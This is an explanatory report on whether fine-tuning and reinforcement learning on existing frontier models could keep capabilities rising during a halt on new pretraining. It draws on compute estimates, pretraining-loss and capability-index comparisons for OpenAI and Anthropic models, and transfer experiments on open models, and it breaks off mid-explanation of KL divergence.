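# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on existing frontier models during a halt on AI training

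## What a halt on new pretraining would leave running

A halt on AI training is a rule, voluntary or legal, under which developers stop training more capable AI models for a time. One version stops only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers would still have their existing models and could keep training them.

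Suppose a laboratory under a pretraining-only halt trains its best existing model for another six months on programming tasks, medical cases with known diagnoses, and problems from physics and chemistry. Whether the laboratory has complied depends on how the rule is worded. It takes evidence to determine whether the model has become more capable in general or only better at code, medicine and science. That evidence also bears on how to word the rule, because a halt that permits later training slows AI only to the extent that later training cannot substitute for new pretraining.

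Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments writing rules for frontier AI largely assumed more advanced capabilities would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to other methods.

### How a model is made

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and all training changes those numbers in small steps. A medical case can illustrate the stages of training. A 58-year-old man has crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm, and the likely diagnosis is a heart attack.

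Pretraining starts with random weights and trains them on trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Suppose the training text includes a case report with the phrase "chest pain spreading to the left arm". Given the words up to "left", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates how each weight affected the probability of "arm", the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which can write a plausible continuation of a case report, a recipe or a computer program. It may still be a poor assistant, because it might follow a question about a patient with another question, as an exam paper would.

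Continued pretraining repeats the original pretraining procedure on new text, such as cardiology textbooks and journals. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a medical case with a good answer written by a physician, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written answer. The model makes, say, sixteen attempts at the case, called rollouts, each with its own chain of reasoning. A grader checks each final diagnosis against the true one, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This feedback is sparser than in pretraining, which gives the model something to learn from at every token. RL on a task that a machine can check gives one grade after thousands or even millions of tokens, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier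 Models* (2025) explains.

All of these stages change the same weights. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes them as nested operations, in which pretraining takes random weights, an intermediate stage takes the output of pretraining, and post-training (the collective name for fine-tuning and RL) takes the output of the intermediate stage. The stages differ in what they train the model on and how much of it they use. An inspector could not split the final weights into separate parts produced by each stage.

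### Why the borders are conventional

Many laboratories now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, which closely resembles continued pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition" and provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) also supplies its own definition, and traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

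The technical features of mid-training do not determine whether it counts as pretraining. *ReMiT* (2026) characterizes it by a move from general web text to better data rich in code, science and reasoning, and by a rapid fall in the learning rate, the size of each step the weights take. A developer can make both changes within one continuous run, and *ReMiT* depicts mid-training as the last phase of the pretraining pipeline. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats it as a distinct stage that improves mathematics, coding and reasoning while preserving the model's basic skills. The training method does not clearly separate mid-training from post-training either, since mid-training data often include material in the question-and-answer format of fine-tuning, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies RL before post-training begins.

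Pretraining has no natural end point either, so the developer decides when to stop. According to a well-known scaling result, the most efficient use of training compute is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but recent production models use hundreds or thousands because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory resumes next-token training of its old model on a trillion tokens of new code. Under a halt on "new pretraining runs", it could call this mid-training and argue that it had not begun a new run. The same work would probably breach a halt on better base models, because it would make the base model better at predicting code. RL on top of an unchanged base model would breach neither kind of halt.

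### Two counting rules

A rule based on computation avoids some of these arguments over names. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and two approximations cover most of the counting a halt would require.

Training costs about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on the economics of frontier training, applies the rule to OpenAI's GPT-4, using reported figures of 280 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

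6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The essay checks this using hardware figures. The run reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months at 33% of their peak speed, which also comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Generating text costs only about 2 × parameters × tokens, because the model makes predictions and corrects nothing. An answer of 10,000 tokens from the same model takes:

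2 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × 10⁴ = 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so estimates for these models should count only the active parameters. The 280 billion in the GPT-4 estimate are active parameters. The total is closer to a trillion, according to the Oxford Martin essay, and using it would make the estimate almost four times too high.

RL uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to train on them. A million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each come to 10¹⁰ tokens. Generating and training once on every token takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in total, roughly a thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The size of this run is illustrative, but it shows how a substantial programme of further training can fall below a threshold designed for pretraining.

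### Measuring the model before and after

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not trained on. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average over the whole text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses the two interchangeably. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods harness an intelligence that comes from this training in prediction.

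A model's measured loss depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists differences in tokenization among the obstacles to regulating by loss.

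Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. So if a laboratory spends six months on RL alone, its model's pretraining loss will not change, however much the model improves.

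A capability index combines a finished model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, kept by the research group Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration in the best score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to use more RL. The timing suggests that these changes contributed to the acceleration, but it does not establish that they did. An index reflects everything a developer has changed, and it can also rise because its benchmarks happen to favour the subjects that developers train on.

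Training a model on one subject can improve its performance on others, which is called transfer, or erode skills it already had, which is called forgetting. The Oxford Martin essay gives reasons to expect little transfer from RL. Google DeepMind had hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would do better at others, but training on one game usually impeded learning the next. The company's Go program was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects at once, so a gain on one benchmark tended to come with gains in areas that developers had not targeted. The essay's hypothesis is that RL improves a model at the tasks developers train it on but does little for its other abilities.

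The Atari comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because those game-playing systems had no broad pretraining. A language model can already read, do arithmetic and plan before RL begins, and practice on code might strengthen skills that medicine also uses. Still, language models show signs of forgetting too. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reports that models trained with RL for conversation play worse chess than comparable models closer to their pretrained state.

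### What counts as progress

If a laboratory trains an existing model further during a halt on pretraining and the model scores higher after six months, there are several possible explanations. The model may have improved only at code, medicine and science. It may have improved at nearly everything, including contract law and translation, which the extra training did not cover. Or it may only be reasoning for longer before it answers.

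Tests can distinguish these cases. To detect general improvement, an evaluator has to test the model on subjects far from the training data and check for losses as well as gains. To measure how much of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, the evaluator has to give the old and new models the same number of tokens. Suppose the old model wrote 1,000 tokens per answer and the new one writes 10,000. By the second counting rule, each answer now takes ten times as much computation. The user still gets a better answer, and training may well account for part of the improvement, since the old model might have wasted the extra tokens. But the laboratory has to supply the extra computation every time someone uses the model, and a limit on inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model) could remove much of the improvement.

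The same cost affects how far a laboratory would want to take this approach. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it eventually becomes cheaper to build a bigger, smarter model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. A halt on pretraining alone would rule that out and leave laboratories with the more expensive option of using more tokens on existing models.

### The 2023 letter and its unsettled wording

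No general halt is in force. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The nearest thing to a pretraining-only halt is Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

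Uncertainty about whether a pause covers further training of existing models goes back at least to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". If power is the test, the pause covers further training of GPT-4 once the result outperforms the original. But the signatories also said that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted research to turn to improving existing systems in ways such as making them more accurate, safe and robust, and much of that work involves more training.

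Nine days later the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". This wording tests size instead of power, and would allow fine-tuning and RL because they ordinarily leave the number of parameters unchanged. Asked what "more powerful" meant, the institute suggested computation as a proxy and said that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not say whether to count each run separately or to add later training to the pretraining underneath. If the threshold were GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the million-rollout run above would use only a thousandth of it when counted separately, but adding later training to pretraining would put GPT-4 over the threshold with its first further update. Neither the letter nor the FAQ mentions fine-tuning.

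Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the letter's request three years later in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers but leave developers free to pretrain or fine-tune on the machines they already had. More recent proposals deal with training directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement with a separate compute cap for post-training. Pachocki has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this measure does not account for advances outside pretraining.

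## GPT-4o, o1 and o3: large gains at almost the same pretraining loss

OpenAI's first reasoning models are the best-documented case of a developer making large gains without a much better base model. Developers train reasoning models, largely through RL, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which answers directly, in May 2024, then the reasoning models o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. In February 2025 it also released GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT-4.5* presents as an example of scaling up unsupervised learning, meaning pretraining.

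The four models come close to a natural experiment, because within a year one company both added reasoning training to a base model of roughly constant quality and built a better base model without reasoning training.

### Losses and scores

In December 2026 Kaplan compared these models' pretraining losses, which Pachocki had published twelve days earlier, with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He did the same for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The losses and AECI scores below come from a report on Kaplan's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives the scores Epoch AI calculated for the same models, with 90% uncertainty ranges.

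| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
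| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

"Claude 3.6" is an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no uncertainty range because Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing that model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the GPT and Claude losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

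The loss fell by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, so the difference equals about five weeks of normal pretraining progress. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, or about fifteen months of progress at the same rate, yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 on the AECI. Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports this argument. He concludes, in a line that Faisal quotes, that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not how much more it can do.

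The OpenAI models rank in the same order on Epoch AI's scores as on Anthropic's version of the index, and none of the four uncertainty ranges in Epoch's scores overlap. The evidence for the Claude models is a little weaker, because the step from 3.5 to 3.6 falls within the margin of error, but 3.7 is clearly ahead of 3.5. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. That could distort comparisons between the two companies' models, but it should matter much less for comparisons within either family.

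GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training of the kind that o1 and o3 received, so its score does not show that better pretraining achieves little. The same training on GPT-4.5's base might have produced a model stronger than o3. The figures show that OpenAI could make large gains without a better base, but not how much more it could have gained with one.

### The gains in years of progress

Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The table applies both rates to Epoch AI's scores to convert index points into time, which is easier to interpret.

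| Step | Gain in points | Time at 6 points a year | Time at 14 points a year | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 2.3 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 | 3.0 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 8.8 | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 9 months |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years | 8 months |

The slower rate is the better guide to what reasoning training added, because Epoch AI fitted the faster one partly to o1 and o3. At the slower rate, OpenAI made about three years of progress in eleven months. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is larger in the AECI scores, at 22 points, which equals 3.7 years of progress at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one.

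These conversions are rough. A statistical model places the benchmarks and the AI models on a common scale, but a rise from 130 to 140 may not reflect the same increase in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. The figures in years show how long the best models took to gain a similar number of points.

### Whether o1 and o3 used GPT-4o's base

Equal loss does not prove that two models began with the same weights. A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it is trained on more text. OpenAI could in principle have pretrained a new base model for o1 that happened to have the same loss as GPT-4o's.

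OpenAI has kept secret how its models are related. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the company's then-recent base models. In an analysis of reasoning training, Epoch AI treats GPT-4o as the likely predecessor of o1 but considers it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1.

The losses are consistent with that account. The same weights, tested in the same way on the same text, should give exactly the same loss, so o3's slightly lower figure suggests that its base had some further training. But the difference is only in the third decimal place, and a small change in how OpenAI ran the test could also produce it.

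If OpenAI made o3's base by continuing to pretrain GPT-4o on newer text, a strict halt on pretraining might have prohibited that step, and OpenAI would have had to apply its RL to the older base. How OpenAI made the base matters less for whether capability can rise while the base stays about as good as before, since the base's loss on OpenAI's own code improved by only about five weeks' worth of progress. However, a new base could be better at medicine or history without its loss on code changing much.

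The Chinese developer DeepSeek has disclosed that it built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, using RL and some supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The gain of 6.6 points is smaller than the gain from GPT-4o to o1. It may understate what reasoning training contributed because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the benefit.

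### How much came from longer answers

Some of o1's advantage comes from the computation it uses when answering. Epoch AI estimated the total advantage, then tried to divide it between training and longer reasoning.

The estimate uses what Epoch AI calls the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which OpenAI would have had to increase GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match the reasoning model. Epoch AI first plotted benchmark scores against training compute for OpenAI's GPT series and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the point at which the curve reached o1's score, read off the corresponding amount of compute, and divided this by the compute used for GPT-4o:

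compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches o1's score ÷ GPT-4o's training compute

On GPQA Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about 9 times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI puts the gain at roughly tenfold when two mathematics tests are included. It thinks OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more compute to train the reasoning models than to train GPT-4o. A halt on pretraining in mid-2024 would therefore have stopped OpenAI from getting this gain by scaling up pretraining roughly tenfold, but not from getting it through reasoning training, which probably needed less than 20% more compute.

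Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" on or off without changing the weights, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Epoch AI assumed that the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. This is plausible because Anthropic had described 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of 3.5. The total gain was again around tenfold, although the estimates ranged from 1 to 100. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of about three from each, since the two effects multiply.

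This division between the effects of training and extended thinking is only approximate. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the effect credited to training also comes from longer answers. Extended thinking then increases the output by another 10 to 20 times. But a model has to learn to use long reasoning well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from the same number of tokens. If so, part of the effect credited to extended thinking is due to training.

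Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It fitted the curve to few models, some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and it ignored other improvements in training methods, which may have made the estimate for reasoning too low. There is good evidence that training produced a large gain, but the split between training and inference compute is uncertain. A limit on inference compute would have removed a substantial part of the improvement, perhaps half on a multiplicative scale.

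### How general the gains were

The improvement extended well beyond mathematics and code. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their counterparts on every benchmark in its collection that had results for both. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and on most of the others the reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher.

Reasoning models did little better, however, at GeoBench, in which models identify where a photograph was taken, or at a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with GPT-4o. A grader can automatically check a mathematical answer but not a short story, so RL has less feedback to train on for writing. This does not explain why o1 outperformed GPT-4.5, a model with a reputation for good writing, on AidanBench,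 which tests open-ended and creative answers.

Benchmarks also overrepresent the tasks on which reasoning training helps most, compared with what people use AI for, because test designers prefer questions with definite answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Three showed a clear acceleration when reasoning models arrived: the capabilities index, a mathematics index, and the "time horizon" calculated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

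The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without external tools. Laboratories have not concentrated their RL on programming under those restrictions. If gains transferred freely from one kind of programming to another, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. The result is only suggestive, because Epoch AI had about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and might have missed a moderate change.

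According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This fits most of these results. It would explain why reasoning training helped on multi-step questions and did much less for locating photographs, which depends more on what the model has seen. It would also mean that a laboratory under a halt could get more out of what its model had already learned but would find it harder to add new knowledge.

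### Later models

GPT-4o had received little RL on reasoning problems, so o1 probably benefited from the easiest gains. Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. A halt that began now would apply to models that have already had this jump, so the relevant evidence is how much developers have gained from an existing base since then.

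Outside commentators have tried to work out which models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series have a new base from their prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end). A jump in price may indicate a new base because larger models usually cost more to run. A later cutoff may also indicate one. Prices below are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Released | Price | Knowledge cutoff | Epoch AI's score |
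|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1.25 / 10 | September 2024 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.75 / 14 | August 2025 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 1.75 / 14 | August 2025 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2.50 / 15 | August 2025 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 / 30 | December 2025 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |

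The commentators infer that every OpenAI flagship from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 came from one pretraining run, that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 shared a second, and that GPT-5.5 began a third with a larger model. None of this comes from OpenAI. Prices and knowledge cutoffs do not prove it, because companies also set prices for commercial reasons and mid-training on recent text can move a cutoff without a new run. The commentators disagree about GPT-5.2, which some consider a continuation of the older base.

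The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 support only part of this history. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, an improvement starting with GPT-5.3, and similar losses for GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5. The similar losses up to GPT-5.2 are consistent with GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5.1 sharing a base. The improvement at GPT-5.3 is evidence against it using the same unchanged base as GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have continued pretraining that base on newer text and more code, which would lower its loss on a test set of code. Whether the base was new or further pretrained, the 3.2 points gained between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may not come from post-training alone.

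Models with similar losses can be compared without knowing which base model each was built on. GPT-5.2 scored 24.5 points more than GPT-4o, which came out nineteen months earlier, with little change in loss. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points more than GPT-4.5, which came out fourteen months earlier, at a similar loss. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

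That conclusion depends on the loss figures being comparable over time. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91, only slightly above GPT-4o's. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between those two models, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for the change. If so, the chart could hide a real improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would still hold, since all three use the same tokenizer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact.

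If GPT-5.1 did use GPT-4o's pretraining run, Epoch AI's scores suggest that the gains from that base were running out. o1 added 13.9 points in seven months, and o3 added another 4.4 in the next four. GPT-5.1 added only 2.6 in the seven months after that, although the index does not measure speed, cost or reliability. GPT-5.2 then added 3.7 points within a month. If GPT-5.2 had a new base, as some commentators believe, the new pretraining run helped in a way the loss figure did not capture, perhaps by giving RL a larger model to work on. A halt on pretraining alone would have prevented that run.

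Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest the opposite. 机器之心 gives Claude Fable 5, released in June, a loss of 0.250 and an AECI score of 169.9, and Fable 5.1, released in August, a loss of 0.248 and a score of 174.6. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than September's Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). By then Anthropic was running thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on, so Fable 5 had already had much more RL than GPT-4o.

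The gain of 4.7 points in two months is large, but it is hard to convert into years of progress. Epoch AI scored Fable 5 at 162.5, more than seven points below Anthropic's figure, so Epoch's yearly trend may not apply to recent AECI scores. The gain and the similar losses indicate that Anthropic could still improve a frontier model substantially in mid-2026 with almost no improvement in pretraining loss, though they do not establish that Fable 5.1 used Fable 5's base.

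## Reinforcement learning on software tasks and its effect on other skills

Experiments on open models suggest that RL on code makes models better at other kinds of programming and often at mathematics, but adds little factual knowledge. Researchers choose the training data in these experiments, so they can test whether training in one subject improves a model's performance in others. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 cannot show this, because laboratories train frontier models on many subjects at once.

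### Training Llama 3 on bug fixes

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta ran the most direct test in *SWE-RL* (2025). They used RL to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a general model that had already had ordinary post-training, on a single task, fixing bugs in real software.

The training problems came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer who wants to change someone else's code there submits a "pull request", and the site keeps a record of the reported problem, the old code and the accepted change. The team collected about 11 million usable pull requests and selected high-quality ones that fixed a described bug. They left out every project that appears in SWE-bench, the test of real bug fixes they planned to use for evaluation.

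In each attempt, the model reads the bug report and the full text of several files, including related ones that need no changes, then reasons and writes an edit. A program compares this edit with the one that the human programmer made:

reward = −1 if the edit has the wrong format; otherwise the similarity of the two edits, from 0 to 1

The program compares only the text and never runs the code. Grading therefore takes little compute, but a correct fix that looks different from the human one earns a low reward. When the team rewarded only exact matches, the model learned more slowly because it almost never earned a reward.

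Training took 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, which makes about 820,000 rollouts. If every rollout had filled the 16,000-token limit, generating them and training on them would have taken about:

8 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4's pretraining.

For comparison, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train a second version of the model on the same pull requests. The training data also included worked reasoning written by the original Llama, plus general coding and conversation data meant to preserve the model's other skills.

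Both methods improved bug fixing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, the original model fixed 5.4% when given the right files and one attempt, compared with 29.6% for the fine-tuned version and 34.8% for the RL version. Much of the improvement came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12% of the time. The paper's headline score of 41.0% comes from a system that generates 500 candidate fixes for each bug and uses tests to choose one.

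The results outside bug fixing are more relevant to a halt:

| Test | Skill | Original Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (two versions) | Using software libraries | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| CRUXEval (input / output) | Working out what code does | 60.5 / 61.9 | 68.4 / 75.1 | 71.6 / 75.5 |
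| MATH (strict / lenient marking) | Competition mathematics | 63.2 / 70.9 | 54.0 / 71.7 | 73.7 / 73.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Wei and colleagues' conclusion that RL on software alone improved general reasoning. Three of the five skills are kinds of programming. The gain in mathematics is 10.5 points under strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format, but only 2.8 points under lenient marking, so most of it came from following instructions about format. General knowledge barely changed, as did the use of software libraries, which depends partly on knowing them. The clearest improvement is in working out what a piece of code does, which requires reasoning through several steps.

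The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score outside bug fixing, but this result too depends on how mathematics is marked. Averaged over the five skills, the fine-tuned model scores 1.3 points below the original with strict marking and 0.7 points above it with lenient marking. The RL model scores higher than both with either marking.

### The same comparison in mathematics

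In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods more closely, using mathematics instead of code. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, and another by RL that rewarded correct final answers.

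| Test | Skill | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA | Questions about a text | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
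| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

To summarise transfer in one number, they divide the improvement elsewhere by the improvement in mathematics:

relative gain on a test = (new score − old score) ÷ old score

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics tests

An index of 50 means other skills improved half as much as mathematics, and a negative index means they got worse. For tests that need little reasoning, such as the last three in the table, the RL model's index is +29 and the fine-tuned model's is −41. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the paper reports +80 for the RL model and +69 for the fine-tuned model.

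These numbers make transfer look larger than it was, because relative gains are huge when a model starts near zero. The planning test accounts for most of the index for other reasoning. Without it, the printed scores give an index of about 15 for the RL model and roughly zero for the fine-tuned one. Removing CoQA reduces the RL model's index on the easier tests from 29 to about 5. RL still did better than supervised fine-tuning, but its benefit to other skills was modest.

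The starting planning score of 10.7 on ACPBench is also doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same base model. The lower score is probably due to how the test was run, for example how the model had to format its answers.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with this model and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using the same mathematics data, and found that RL also causes forgetting. The Qwen model improved at programming and planning, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6, and it became worse at deciding which harmful requests to refuse. The two models' scores often moved in opposite directions. Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Supervised fine-tuning harmed other skills far more, reducing Qwen's score for following instructions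 to 22.0, but in this experiment it taught competition mathematics better than RL did.

They also trained a version of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. It scored 46.2 on AIME 2024 and 72.1 in planning, compared with 33.1 and 66.1 for the version trained on mathematics alone. This is good evidence that training on code can help with mathematics, though it comes from only one training run of each kind, and the programming problems may have been better practice material.

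### Why RL tends to forget less

The usual explanation is that in RL a model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a bug has two good fixes. Before training, the model writes fix A 60% of the time, fix B 10% of the time, and a wrong fix the other 30%. The grader accepts A and B and rejects the rest. Each update changes the model slightly, and the updated model then makes a new batch of attempts. In the ideal case, the wrong fixes eventually disappear and A and B keep their original ratio of six to one, ending at 86% and 14%.

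Now suppose the developer uses supervised fine-tuning instead, with examples that all happen to contain fix B. Training pushes B towards 100%, although the model rarely wrote it before. Both models now fix the bug, but this one has moved much further from its old behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

KL divergence = Σ new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

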